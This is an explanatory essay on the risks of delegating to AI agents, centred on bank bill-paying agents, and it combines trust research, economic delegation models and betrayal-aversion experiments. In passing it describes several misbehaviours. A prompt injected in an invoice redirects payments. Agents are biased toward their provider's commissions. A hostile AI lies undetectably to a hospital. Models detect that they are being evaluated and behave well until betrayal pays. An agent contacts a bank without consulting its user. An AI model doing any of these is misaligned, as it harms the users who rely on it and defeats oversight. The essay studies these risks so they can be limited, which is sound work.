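# Why delegating to an AI agent feels risky or safe: control, betrayal and shared interests

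## What a person hands over when delegating to an AI agent

An AI agent is software that takes a goal from a person, works out the steps and carries them out, usually with a language model choosing each step. For example, a customer might connect an agent to her bank account and ask it to pay her electricity, water and rent as they fall due. She is then a delegator, a person who hands a task or decision to someone or something else (economists say "principal"). The agent's authority is the set of actions she has permitted, such as paying those three bills from her checking account without touching her savings. If she lets it go ahead because she expects it to act well, she trusts it, meaning she is willing to be exposed to what it does.

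By the autumn of 2026, bank customers had begun to give their logins to AI assistants such as Meta's Muse. Within a week in October, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup made clear that they would block agents that log in as the customer. Wells Fargo allowed these logins at the customer's own risk.

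### Advice and delegation

An agent with read-only access to a bank account can only give advice. It sees the balance and past payments, and can tell the customer that her electricity bill is due on Friday or that she spends a lot on restaurants, but she has to pay the bill herself. Bad advice costs her nothing until she acts on it, so she has a chance to notice the mistake first. With write access, the agent makes the payment and she loses that chance. David Sacks, the White House AI czar, put full write access in "a different risk category", according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026). TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (2026) reports that Google and Anthropic were offering read-only finance tools by November.

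There is some evidence that people trust an agent less when it sends something on their behalf. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science undergraduates do five chores with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and rate it after each on scales from 1 to 5. Trust fell most sharply, to 3.10, when the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor, and the wish that it would ask first reached 4.65. Trust held up better when the agent checked which file to hand in for a grade, a task with higher stakes but an answer the student could verify. The students also disliked it when the agent acted without a preview, even when they rated the result a success, a reaction Pochampally and colleagues call "delegation regret". The sample is small, and only one of the five tasks involved sending anything, so the drop in trust may partly reflect that the recipient was a professor.

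The line between keeping a decision and delegating it is also less clear in practice. A customer who presses "approve" on every payment the agent proposes, without reading, still formally authorizes each payment but has effectively handed the decision to the agent.

### Access, discretion and the power to bind

The crudest way to give an agent access is to share the password. National Law Review points out that a bank's computers treat an agent with the customer's password as the customer, with all the same permissions. If she tells the agent to leave her savings alone, nothing at the bank enforces that instruction, because it exists only in their conversation. The agent can therefore have access to far more than she has authorized it to use.

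She also gives up the choice of means. Users of older software specified each operation, but Cheong, Hua and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that with an AI agent, the person specifies ends and the system chooses means. "Pay the rent on time" leaves open which day, through which payment service, and what to do if the balance is short. However carefully she words the instruction, she will not foresee every such question, and the agent decides the rest without her.

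Then there are the other people involved. An agent can confirm an order or accept a payment plan, and CBS News mentions one that called a bank with a complaint without consulting the account holder. Under US agency law, the body of rules on acting for others, a principal bears the consequences of what an agent does within its authority, mistakes included, as Cheong and colleagues explain. Wells Fargo's new terms go further. The bank treats an AI agent's instructions as the customer's own and holds her responsible even where the agent exceeds its mandate, according to the Swedish business site Realtid's *Bankerna* (2026). Federal law gives her limited help. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act's definition of an "unauthorized" transfer, which National Law Review's *Fraud Exception to Unauthorized Electronic Transfers Under the Electronic Funds Transfer Act* quotes, excludes transfers by a person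 to whom the consumer gave the means of access, until she notifies the bank. (The definition speaks of "a person other than the consumer", which fits software awkwardly, and Realtid adds that the banks' disclaimers hold only as far as the law allows.)

*Rise of the machines* (Candrian and Scherer, 2022) describes delegation as a transfer of power and a loss of control. It is risky because the customer has to hand over the power before she knows how the agent will use it. She could check every payment beforehand, but then she would gain little by delegating. Jake Williams, a security analyst quoted in Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026), attributes the danger to the same autonomy that makes an agent useful.

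A human financial adviser would owe the customer loyalty and care in return for this exposure, and she could sue if he failed her. Cheong and colleagues argue that liability cannot discipline an AI agent, because it has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose, and that blame is hard to assign among the companies that train, host and adapt it. Other legal scholars think the provider could be held liable for the agent, as an employer is for its employees. Until that question is settled, the customer is bound much as if she had hired a person, but she has less protection.

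### How it can go wrong

Suppose an agent pays $400 from the account that it should not have paid. One possible cause is low capability, which is how well an agent can do a task when it is trying to do what the delegator wants. For example, the agent may have misread a scanned water bill and paid the annual amount instead of the monthly one.

Or perhaps the agent was pursuing something else. Alignment of interests is the degree to which the agent pursues the outcomes the delegator wants. The agent's provider may earn a commission whenever a customer takes up a partner's payment plan, and may have built the agent to favour that plan. Cheong and colleagues cite a test by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 language models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Misalignment can also arise without a commercial motive. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent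 AI Delegation* that designers may give a system an imperfect objective, which it then satisfies in ways they never intended. An agent rewarded in training for clearing unpaid bills might pay one that the customer meant to dispute.

A mistake of either kind may still do little harm if somebody catches it. If the agent repeats a wrong payment every hour through the night and the customer finds out at breakfast, most of the loss occurs because nobody could stop it in time. Controllability is the delegator's power to limit, watch, stop or reverse what the agent does. It depends partly on the task: Tomašev and colleagues class drafting an email as reversible, and sending one or executing a trade as irreversible. Controllability also differs from authority, because a customer can withdraw an agent's permission and still be unable to stop it. Wells Fargo expects customers to withdraw that permission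 in time and to keep proof of having done so. Realtid reports that Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if the customer can prove that she told the agent to stop and it carried on anyway.

Capability, alignment and controllability can each change while the other two stay the same. If a customer switches to a model that reads invoices better, from the same provider and under the same spending cap, only capability changes. If the customer keeps the same model but its provider signs a commission deal, alignment falls while skill and the cap stay the same. More skill does not make the agent safer in that case, since a more capable agent can steer the customer more smoothly. If the customer keeps the model and provider but replaces the shared password with a connection that caps payments at $300 and holds each one for a day, only controllability changes.

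Betrayal is harm from an agent that acts against the trust placed in it, as distinct from accident or bad luck. A customer who loses $400 has had bad luck if a power cut delayed her rent and the landlord charged a fee. She has suffered an accident if the agent misread a digit, and a betrayal if the provider promised to take no commissions and then built the agent to collect one. An agent can also be poorly aligned with a customer without betraying her, as when she picks a free agent with divided interests, knowing that its provider makes its money from commissions.

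People may turn down a risk of betrayal even when they would accept the same odds from chance. Economists call this betrayal aversion and have measured it in laboratory games. They have also measured a control premium, the expected gain a person gives up to decide for herself. A customer with a large enough control premium would keep paying her own bills even if she knew the agent made fewer mistakes.

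When an agent fails, its user may not be able to tell whether it was incapable or disloyal. For example, an invoice can contain text that instructs the agent to send the money elsewhere, and an agent that complies pays a thief. Cheong and colleagues attribute such cases to technical limits, because the agent processes all text in the same way and cannot reliably separate its user's instructions from a stranger's. An engineer would call this a capability failure, but to a user who has lost her rent money, it may feel much more like disloyalty.

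### Two accounts of trust

The most widely cited definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party in the expectation that they will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not she can monitor or control them. Trust depends on her general readiness to trust and on how she perceives the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in the relevant domain, benevolence is goodwill towards the truster in particular, aside from a profit motive, and integrity is adherence to principles that she finds acceptable. These three vary independently. For example, a potential mentor may be brilliant and honest but have no attachment to the junior colleague who needs help.

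In this model, a person compares her trust in another party with the perceived risk of the situation, meaning the possible gains and losses apart from anything about that party. She goes ahead if her trust is greater. The customer might let the agent pay a $60 water bill but not the rent, even though she trusts it equally in both cases.

Mayer and colleagues also separate trust from risk in general. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather, because there is no other party to be vulnerable to. Software falls somewhere between the weather and a colleague. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on autopilots, industrial plants and similar systems, Lee and See argue that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. They add that people may attribute motives to it anyway, especially when it speaks. They say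 trust in a machine rests on its performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works and whether its methods suit the situation) and its purpose (why its designers built it). They were writing about systems such as autopilots, and the premise that machines lack intentions is harder to defend for an agent that picks its own means. Their point about designers still applies to a provider that earns commissions.

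| Term | Mayer and colleagues | Lee and See | Paying the bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Ability | Performance, partly process | The agent reads the invoice and pays the right sum |
| Alignment of interests | Benevolence and integrity | Purpose, partly process | It picks the cheapest way to pay, whoever earns the commission |
| Controllability | Outside trust | Not a basis of trust | The customer can cap, delay or cancel a payment |

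The categories match only loosely in places. Lee and See pair process with integrity, but knowing how a system works also helps a person predict its mistakes. Benevolence is narrower than alignment. A provider with no goodwill towards a customer may still want her bills paid correctly because she would otherwise cancel her subscription. If she relies on that motive, Mayer and colleagues would say she is cooperating without trust, since she is hardly vulnerable.

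Control can also substitute for trust. People cooperate with others they distrust when someone will punish deceit, and Tomašev and colleagues describe delegation as "trustless" when the result is easy to verify. A customer who thinks poorly of her agent could sensibly let it pay the water bill with a $60 cap and a day's delay. But she learns less about the agent that way. Mayer and colleagues warn that strong controls can keep trust from growing, because good conduct may only be a response to the controls. Two years of correct payments under the cap are weak evidence of what the agent would do with the whole account. The evidence is even weaker if the agent can tell when somebody is checking. Tomašev and colleagues cite controlled studies in which language models detected that they were being evaluated.

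### Felt risk and actual risk

Felt risk is how dangerous delegation seems to the delegator, while actual risk is how often and how badly it goes wrong. Lee and See describe a related mismatch as poor calibration, which can be overtrust, when trust exceeds what a system can do, or distrust, when trust falls short of it. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Calibration in this sense concerns capability, but the customer can also misjudge her provider's interests, or assume that the bank will reverse a payment when it won't.

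Bank executives called the arrival of agents in customer accounts "horrifying", according to National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #514* (2026). Yet Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* (2026) noted no confirmed reports of customers losing money through this activity. Schwab's chief executive said that "not many" agents were being blocked at his firm each day, according to Nair, Basil and colleagues' Reuters report, *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). This doesn't prove that the actual risk is low, because few people were using such agents and banks were blocking them. The executives' alarm is also weak evidence of how risky the agents feel, because banks have money at stake. National Law Review cites an estimate that agents could cost banks $47 billion a year by moving idle cash into better-paying accounts.

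Researchers study delegation with formal models, experiments and surveys. An economist can use a formal model to work out when the customer gains by delegating, for any assumed error rate and overlap of interests, but the real error rate has to come from somewhere else. Experimenters can hold the odds of a loss fixed and change only its source, which makes experiments the best way to find out what causes a feeling, though they usually involve small sums and artificial tasks. Surveys reach many more people and record what they fear and what they say they would hand over. Mayer and colleagues insist on separating such answers from behavior, because researchers can measure willingness to take a risk with a questionnaire but can measure risk-taking only by watching what people do. They count monitoring as a sign that a person is not taking the risk.

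Usage records show what people do when they delegate, such as which permissions they grant and how often they interrupt the agent. They cover only people who chose to use an agent, and they don't show motives, since a customer who approves everything may trust the agent or may just be busy. When they also track outcomes, they are the most likely source of evidence about actual risk. Case reports can show that a particular failure is possible, and often how it happened, but they seldom include how many times an agent did the same job without incident, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

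## Models of when delegation is worth the risk

A customer who doesn't know how often her agent fails can still work out how low the failure rate would have to be for delegation to be worthwhile. Economists have built models for such questions since 1977, when Bengt Holmström introduced the delegation problem. His *On The Theory of Delegation* and the many models that followed describe a principal facing a decision that depends on something she does not know. Her agent knows more about it but has somewhat different aims. She can decide without his knowledge, or she can let him decide and accept that he will use it partly for his own ends.

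### Bias against ignorance

Suppose a customer moves money from savings into checking on the first of each month, before she knows what that month's bills will come to. If she moves too little, a payment bounces, and if she moves too much, she loses interest. The bills vary from month to month with a standard deviation of $300, and the best she can do alone is to move the average amount every time. (The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.)

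Models in this tradition usually square the gap between what someone did and what would have been right, so a $200 miss is four times as bad as a $100 miss. If we count in hundreds of dollars, the customer's average loss is 3² = 9, which is the variance of her bills. *Confidence and Organizations* (2026) shows that any principal who decides without information likewise picks the expected value, and her average loss equals the variance of what she does not know.

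Suppose she considers an agent that can see the invoices. Its provider earns money on checking balances and has built it to move $200 too much, so its bias, b, is 2. It also makes random errors with a standard deviation of $100, so its error variance, s², is 1. In any month the agent misses by b + e, where e is that month's random error. The squared miss is b² + 2be + e², and the middle term averages zero because the random errors do. The average squared miss is therefore b² + s² = 4 + 1 = 5, which is less than the 9 she would average without the agent, so she delegates. She would refuse if her bills were steadier, say with a variance of 4, because the agent's knowledge would then reduce her average squared miss by less than its bias adds.

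The answer can change if there is a small chance that the agent is hostile, perhaps because a thief has hijacked it. Suppose the chance is 5% and the loss is 100, the equivalent of a $1,000 miss. Her expected loss from delegating is now 9.75, and she refuses. She could add oversight, such as holding each transfer for a day while she reviews it. If the time and delay count as a loss of 1, and the reviews catch half of the hostile transfers, the total falls to 8.25 and she accepts.

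Finally, suppose that each betrayal that gets through hurts her by 40 points beyond the money lost. Laboratory experiments suggest that betrayal does hurt people in this additional way. Hostile transfers get through in 2.5% of cases, so this adds 1 point to her average loss, and she refuses again.

| What she takes into account | Cost of delegating | Choice, if acting alone costs 9 |
|---|---|---|
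| Bias and error | 4 + 1 = 5 | Delegate |
| A 5% chance of a hostile agent | 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 100 = 9.75 | Refuse |
| Oversight that halves the hostile loss and costs 1 | 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 50 + 1 = 8.25 | Delegate |
| A felt cost of 40 per betrayal | 8.25 + 0.025 × 40 = 9.25 | Refuse |

She can also use the calculation to find the highest chance of a hostile agent at which delegation is still worthwhile. That limit is about 4.2% without oversight, 6.7% with it, and 4.6% with oversight once the felt cost is added. If the chance were only 1%, she should delegate without oversight, because the daily hold would save her 0.5 and cost her 1.

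An observer couldn't tell why the customer in the last row refused. Another customer who would feel no extra hurt from betrayal, but who puts the chance of a hostile agent at 7%, would refuse the same agent under the same oversight. This second customer may be wrong about the odds, whereas the customer in the table knows the odds and dislikes one of the outcomes. The actual risk of losing money is the same in the last two rows. If the hurt of betrayal is real, avoiding it is as sensible as avoiding any other harm.

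### Caps, advice and vetoes

The customer can also give the agent partial control. Holmström showed that, under simple assumptions, a principal does best by letting the agent choose freely within a range. Suppose her bills are equally likely to come to anything between $500 and $1,500, and the agent reads them perfectly but always moves $200 too much. Without a limit, her average loss is 4, measured as the square of the error in hundreds of dollars. The best cap is $1,300, which the agent hits whenever the bills are above $1,100. Bills in that range average $1,300, so the cap is also her own best guess for those months. Her average loss falls to about 2.9.

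Holmström's model gives two rules of thumb. A principal should give more freedom to an agent whose preferences are closer to hers (the "Ally Principle") and to one who is better informed (the "Uncertainty Principle"). But Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, found that both rules can fail for agents with a moderate bias when there are only finitely many possible situations.

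A cautious customer might prefer to give the agent read-only access and ask only for its advice. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared delegating with asking for advice and found that delegating is better as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Foerster and Habermacher describe this as a choice between losing control and losing information. Asking for advice loses information because a biased adviser has a reason to distort what he says. If he knows that the customer will subtract $200 from his figure, he can add another $200. She expects this too, so she can learn only roughly what he knows.

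This argument depends on the adviser reacting to being second-guessed. If software recommends $200 too much every month and never adapts, the customer can subtract $200, leaving only its random errors. Her loss is then 1, plus the time she spends making the transfer, compared with 5 if she delegates. Dessein's result seems more likely to apply to an agent that learns from which of its recommendations she accepts.

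He also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. An "approve" button on each payment is a veto. In the worked example, all of its value comes from the 5% of cases in which the agent is hostile, where the conflict is about as extreme as it can be.

A veto may also do less than it appears to. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In their model, the principal finds out what the available projects are worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. A principal who is informed picks her favourite project, worth B. If she is not, and the agent is, she accepts his proposal, which is worth αB to her on average. The parameter α measures how congruent their interests are.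 Her expected payoff is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B,

minus the cost of informing herself. Suppose that she is informed 20% of the time, the agent is informed 90% of the time, α is 0.8 and B is 100. She expects 77.6 before her own costs, and 57.6 of it comes from proposals she approves without being able to judge them. The agent has real authority in those cases. She is not being lazy, since rejecting his proposals would leave her with nothing or with a blind guess. Aghion and Tirole add that an overloaded principal, with too many decisions to look into, ends up endorsing many projects that are not the best for her.

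They nonetheless see a reason to give up formal authority. An employee has more incentive to look for good projects when he knows that his boss can no longer overrule him. This reason applies poorly to AI agents, because software doesn't search less thoroughly for fear that the customer will reject what it finds. Dessein's case against the veto also depends on an agent who responds to it strategically. If an agent neither searches less nor responds strategically because of a veto, keeping one has few drawbacks for the customer beyond the time it takes.

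### Misaligned but worth using

Dessein, like Aghion and Tirole, assumes that the principal knows how biased her agent is. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, call this assumption unrealistic for AI systems. Uncertainty about the bias itself raises the expected loss from delegating. For example, if the agent handling the monthly transfers is equally likely to have a bias of 0 or 4, its average bias is still 2, but its average squared bias is 8 instead of 4. Including its errors, the expected loss is 9, so the customer would do just as well alone.

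Herrmann and colleagues model a delegator who weighs the agent's values, the accuracy of its beliefs, and its reach (the problems and options it has access to), and who may be unsure about any of them. They distinguish between handing over every possible decision and handing over some.

The conditions for delegating every possible decision are severe. Even if the agent shares her values completely, she must have "total trust" in its beliefs. This means that for any payoff and any amount t, if she learns that the agent expects the payoff to be at least t, she must expect at least t as well. If the agent may also have different values, then once she learns what it believes and values, she must rank any two actions as it does. This is because some decisions have only two options. If she and the agent would rank some pair of actions differently, she could face exactly that choice and regret having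 delegated it.

The conditions for delegating are looser when the task is narrower. In one example, a woman can bet only on whether it will rain, and she puts the chance at 50%. Her agent will estimate either 60% or 40%, but she believes it is badly underconfident, so that 60% means certain rain and 40% means none. If a ticket costs 55 cents and pays a dollar when it rains, she would not buy it herself, but the agent will buy it exactly when it will rain. At 90 cents, the agent won't buy even when its estimate is 60%, although she would if she knew that estimate. She disagrees with the agent about that ticket but is still right to let it handle all her rain bets, because she would never have done better by deciding alone.

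To judge an agent on a limited range of tasks, Herrmann and colleagues add up the expected cost of its mistakes, subtract the gains from its correct choices, and compare the result with the delegator's own. They illustrate this with a woman, Alice, who can open a box or leave it closed, and an agent, Bob, who gets to rule out one of the amounts that might be inside. In the first case the box holds −5, 3 or 8. Alice always opens it and makes 2 on average. Bob is better informed, but he values whatever is inside at either 4 more or 3 less than she does. If he decides, she makes about 1.92, so she should keep the decision. (Their published score for Bob leaves out two of the gains in their own table, but the conclusion survives the correction.)

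Another box holds −400, 25, 100 or 225. Alice would never open it, since the average is negative. Bob gives large sums less weight, so to him a loss of 400 is only four times as bad as a gain of 25 is good, whereas to her it is sixteen times as bad. Once he has ruled out 25, he opens the box even though it may still hold −400. She would leave it closed if she knew what he knew. His choices would still bring her about $23 on average. Herrmann and colleagues have her pay him a fee of $50 and conclude that she should still delegate. In plain dollars this is wrong, because the fee is larger than the gain. Their method counts every avoided loss as a gain, and adding the fee makes the avoided losses look bigger. With a fee of $20 the example works, and Alice comes out ahead on average even though Bob doesn't share her attitude to risk.

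An agent's wider reach can make delegation worthwhile even when the agent is no better informed. In a third example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but she has access to three boxes and he has access to five. The two extra boxes hold only positive amounts. If every box is equally likely to come up, she makes about 0.67 on average and he makes 1.90, so he could keep a good part of the difference and she would still gain. Herrmann and colleagues point out that she would gain even if the agent tried to minimize her payoff, provided that its worst option is better than her best. But wider reach can also bring worse problems, as when an agent that opens every email attachment runs into fake invoices that the customer would have deleted unread.

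A person can therefore have good reason to use an agent she knows is misaligned, as people do when they pay a financial adviser. But she would be wrong to give that agent authority over everything. Herrmann and colleagues prove the conditions for full delegation, but their examples show only that limited delegation can be worthwhile. Whether it is worthwhile for a particular AI agent depends on the agent's error rate, its values and the problems it will face, none of which they measured.

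### An agent that may be friend or foe

Herrmann and colleagues' delegator needs a probability for each way the agent might be misaligned. In Fudenberg and Liang's *Friend or Foe* (2026), the delegator has no such probabilities. The AI's objective is either identical to hers or the opposite, and she doesn't know which. She also doesn't know how the data she gives the AI relate to the outcome she cares about. She considers the best case, in which the AI is aligned and the data are as useful as they could be, and the worst case, in which the AI has the opposite objective and the data help it do as much harm as possible. She then weights the two cases according to how cautious she is.

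The main example is a medical treatment that is worth +1 for a patient it helps and −1 for a patient it harms. Of 900 patients, 400 would benefit, but the hospital can't tell which. Acting alone, the hospital treats nobody and scores 0, because the treatment would harm more patients than it helped. It can instead let the AI pick the patients and protect itself by fixing how many the AI must pick. With a quota of 400, an aligned AI picks everyone who would benefit and scores +400, while a hostile one picks 400 of the other 500 and scores −400. With a quota of 100, the scores are +100 and −100.

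If the hospital plots the best case against the worst case for different quotas, the results lie on a line with a slope of −1. Each place in the quota gains one point if an aligned AI fills it and loses one point if a hostile AI does. (If most patients would benefit, the hospital treats everyone by default, and the same trade applies to each patient it lets the AI exclude.) A smaller quota limits the damage but doesn't improve the ratio of possible gain to possible loss. A hospital that puts more than half the weight on the worst case should therefore not use the AI, and one that puts less than half on it should use the full quota. The slope is −1 because a benefit and a harm count equally. If a harm counted double, the hospital in this example would risk two points for each point it might gain.

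Limiting the AI's data does improve the ratio of possible gain to possible loss. Suppose the hospital gives the AI only data that cannot single out any group in which fewer than a third of the patients would benefit. The data can then identify at most 150 patients who are certain to benefit, because at least a third of the other 750, or 250 patients, must benefit too. With a quota of 150, an aligned AI scores +150. At worst, a hostile AI picks a group in which a third benefit, helping 50 patients and harming 100, for a score of −50. The hospital now stands to gain three points for every point it risks. If it puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case, this arrangement scores 25, compared with −100 for the quota of 400 with unlimited data.

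In Fudenberg and Liang's model, the best limits on an AI's inputs depend on whether the treatment is likely to help. When it is unlikely to help, they would let the AI see anything that identifies clear beneficiaries but restrict information about who would be harmed. An aligned AI mostly needs the first kind of information to choose whom to treat, so the restriction mainly hinders a hostile AI, which needs the second kind to choose whom to harm. When the treatment is likely to help, they reverse the advice because the AI's job is then to find the few patients who should not be treated.

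They also work out that the hospital should use the AI first in groups where the treatment is about as likely to succeed as to fail. In their example, three age groups have success rates of 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10. As the hospital grows more cautious, it stops using the AI in the 1/10 group first and in the 4/9 group last. The hospital can't guarantee a success rate among treated patients above the group's overall rate, so in the 1/10 group, even the tightest limits would let a hostile AI harm nine of every ten patients it treats.

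The quota limits the harm from a lie that the hospital could not detect. In the first version of the paper, from 2025, the AI reports who is likely to benefit and the hospital acts on the report. Suppose the 40% of patients who would benefit are exactly those with a certain trait. A hostile AI can report that nobody with the trait benefits and that two-thirds of the others do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, which matches the hospital's records, so the hospital treats everyone without the trait, 60% of its patients, and none of them benefit. Under a quota, a hostile AI can still choose the wrong patients, but it can't get more of them treated than the quota allows.

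Fudenberg and Liang's warning about data applies to capability too. If the agent in the worked example stops making errors, the customer saves 0.95. But if the same improvement lets a hostile version take 120 instead of 100, she loses another 1 on average and ends up 0.05 worse off.

However, their input limits would be hard to put into practice. In the model, the designer can choose exactly how informative the data is. A real hospital would have to know what a capable AI could infer from the records it sees, and a bank customer is even less likely to know what her agent can work out from two years of transactions. The model also simplifies alignment by treating it as all or nothing. An agent that moves $200 too much is neither fully aligned nor fully misaligned, and Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment to future work.

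### Matching authority to the task

The *Intelligent AI Delegation* framework that Tomašev and colleagues proposed at Google DeepMind is a set of design recommendations and contains no such calculations. They did not test it on users or on working agents. Many of its recommendations amount to giving an agent more authority where someone can easily check and undo its work.

Tomašev and colleagues would give a reputable agent standing permission for routine tasks with low stakes and reversible effects. A customer might, for example, let her agent sort past payments into categories at any time. For high-stakes tasks, they would grant access only when the agent needs it and only until the task ends, with human approval where appropriate. They would limit which operations an agent can perform as well as which account it can use, so that it could, for example, read certain rows of a database but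 not change them. An agent that passes part of the job to another agent should hand on only the permissions that part requires.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend splitting a task that is hard to check into smaller pieces until someone can verify the result of each one. "Sort out my finances" is almost impossible to check, but "List every subscription I haven't used for three months" is easier, and the customer can then decide which ones to cancel. This doesn't work for some tasks because success is a matter of taste, and for those they expect the human to keep giving feedback as the work goes on.

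An agent's authority can also grow as it builds a good record. A new agent might work under a spending cap and mandatory oversight, while a proven one works with little intervention. If an agent's reputation suddenly drops or its behavior looks suspicious, the system should cancel its permissions automatically. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could inflate its record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

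In the worked example, oversight costs less when a task is easier to check, and the loss of 100 shrinks when a task is easier to undo. The customer's daily hold saves her 2.5 points, but acting alone costs 9, so she will delegate only if the hold costs less than 1.75. If each transfer took an hour to verify, she would probably do better to make it herself. Tomašev and colleagues similarly conclude that for small tasks, the cost of negotiating, contracting and verifying can exceed the value of the work. They suggest skipping elaborate safeguards for short, predictable tasks that don't matter much.

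Reversibility also determines what should happen after a failure. The proposed system may automatically hand a failed step to another agent if the step is reversible, but should stop or call a human if it is irreversible and important. The weakness is that somebody has to classify the task correctly beforehand, and a task's reversibility can change. For example, a bank transfer is reversible while the bank is holding it and may be irreversible an hour later.

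### What the delegator has to know

Economists developed these models for people and firms. One contributor to the Alignment Forum discussion of *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* declined to draw strong conclusions from them about how much AI agents will take for themselves, because the models are brittle and AIs will probably be very different from humans. Three of the models' usual assumptions look especially doubtful when a person delegates to an AI agent.

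In these models, the customer knows the odds or at least has reasonable beliefs about them. But the 5% chance of a hostile agent in the worked example was arbitrary, and the customer's choice changes if the chance is really 7%. She has little to base a better figure on, and experiments suggest that people misjudge how well an agent's interests match theirs. Some recent models don't require these odds. In *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026), the principal doesn't know how likely the different situations are, so she judges each rule by its lowest expected payoff across all possible distributions. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) also covers a principal who knows only the direction and upper limit of the agent's bias. Her best rule is the one she would use if the bias were always at that limit, and it also protects her against all smaller biases.

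This kind of caution can lead a customer to reject an agent she would be better off using. Suppose the transfer agent's bias could be anything up to 4, and she can only accept or reject it. If she plans for the worst, she will expect a loss of 16 + 1 = 17 and reject the agent, which would be a mistake if its bias was 2. The principals in both papers can do better than simply accepting or rejecting an agent, but their rules involve deliberate randomness, which few bank customers would use to decide how much to let their agent do. A principal in *Prior-Free Delegation* can make some outcomes less predictable to discourage misleading reports, but this lowers her own payoff.

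These models also treat the agent's interests as fixed. Aghion and Tirole take congruence as given, although they mention that recruitment, training and rules could change it. In *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026), the principal can shift the agent's bias through measures such as training and internal controls, but she cannot rewrite its objective. Reducing bias matters a lot when losses grow with its square. Cutting the transfer agent's bias from $200 to $100 would save the customer up to 3 points, three times as much as eliminating its errors. However, AI agents are usually trained by their providers, who may have reasons to increase the bias, so a calculation that favoured delegation may no longer hold after an update.

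Someone who delegates repeatedly can learn from the results. Herrmann and colleagues describe a delegator who keeps choosing between acting and delegating, sees how each turns out, and settles on the better one. In their preliminary simulations, a standard learning algorithm found the best policy. They warn that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. Their simulated agents also followed fixed policies, and the method would do badly against a hostile agent that behaved well until the stakes were high enough to make betrayal worthwhile.

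The last assumption is that she can state what she wants. In the transfer example there is a right amount each month, and both she and the agent could in principle work it out. Aghion and Tirole start from a harder case, in which nobody can describe the possible projects in advance, so the contract can settle only who decides. An AI agent's user is often in the same position. If she tells the agent to avoid bounced payments but forgets to say that she wants her savings to earn interest, it may move far too much money every month. She then loses b², as she would if the provider had built the agent to profit from her balance, but here a better instruction would fix the problem.

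Sometimes she can't give the agent complete instructions. She may not know how much interest she would give up to avoid one bounced payment until she sees what the agent proposes. A preview then helps her decide what she wants, as well as catching errors. The formula b² + s² leaves out this benefit because it takes the right amount as given.

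## Experiments on fear of betrayal

The customer turned down the transfer agent because each betrayal would hurt her by 40 points beyond the money lost. That figure was arbitrary, but economists have been measuring this extra hurt since the early 2000s, first when people rely on each other and more recently when they rely on machines.

### The odds people demand

Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, offered students in the Boston area a choice between a sure $10 and a gamble that paid $15 or $8. A draw of marbles decided the outcome for some students, and an anonymous second student decided it for others. The second student could either give each of them $15 or take $22 and leave the first student $8.

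Someone who cares only about her average earnings should take the gamble if her chance of getting $15 is at least 2/7, or about 29%. If the chance is p, the gamble is worth 15p + 8(1 − p) on average, which equals 10 when p is 2/7.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked each student for her minimum acceptable probability, the lowest chance of the good outcome at which she would give up the sure $10. Then they revealed the actual chance. If that chance was at least as high as her minimum, she gambled. Otherwise, she received the $10.

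Under this rule she does best by answering honestly, since her answer can't change the odds. Suppose she would gamble at 40% or higher but writes 60%. If the actual chance turns out to be 50%, she gets $10 and misses a gamble she wanted. If she instead writes 20% and the actual chance is 30%, she has to take a gamble she didn't want.

The odds were also the same whoever decided. Of the 31 second students, 9 chose to reward trust, so the experimenters put 29 white marbles and 71 black ones in the bowl.

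A betrayed student ends up $14 behind the person who betrayed her, and she might refuse the gamble simply because she dislikes unequal payoffs. Bohnet and Zeckhauser therefore ran a version in which the second student received the same payments but had no choice to make, because the marbles decided for both. In this version, students demanded a 32% chance of the good outcome on average. When the second student decided, they demanded 54%. (With marbles and no second student at all, the average was 37%, which is not significantly different from 32%.)

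A student who demands at least a 54% chance that a stranger will reward trust would turn down the gamble at even odds. The gamble is then worth $11.50 on average, so the student gives up $1.50 by taking the sure $10 to avoid relying on one. In the experiment itself, only 29% of the second students were prepared to reward trust, so the gamble was worth $10.03 and refusing it cost about 3 cents on average.

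Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) repeated the experiment with students in five more countries and combined the results with the American ones.

| Country | Minimum when chance decides | Minimum when a person decides | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | 47% | 72% | 25 points |
| United States | 32% | 54% | 22 points |
| Turkey | 33% | 49% | 16 points |
| Switzerland | 40% | 51% | 11 points |
| China | 49% | 58% | 9 points |
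| Brazil | 43% | 51% | 8 points |
| All six | 40% | 55% | 15 points |

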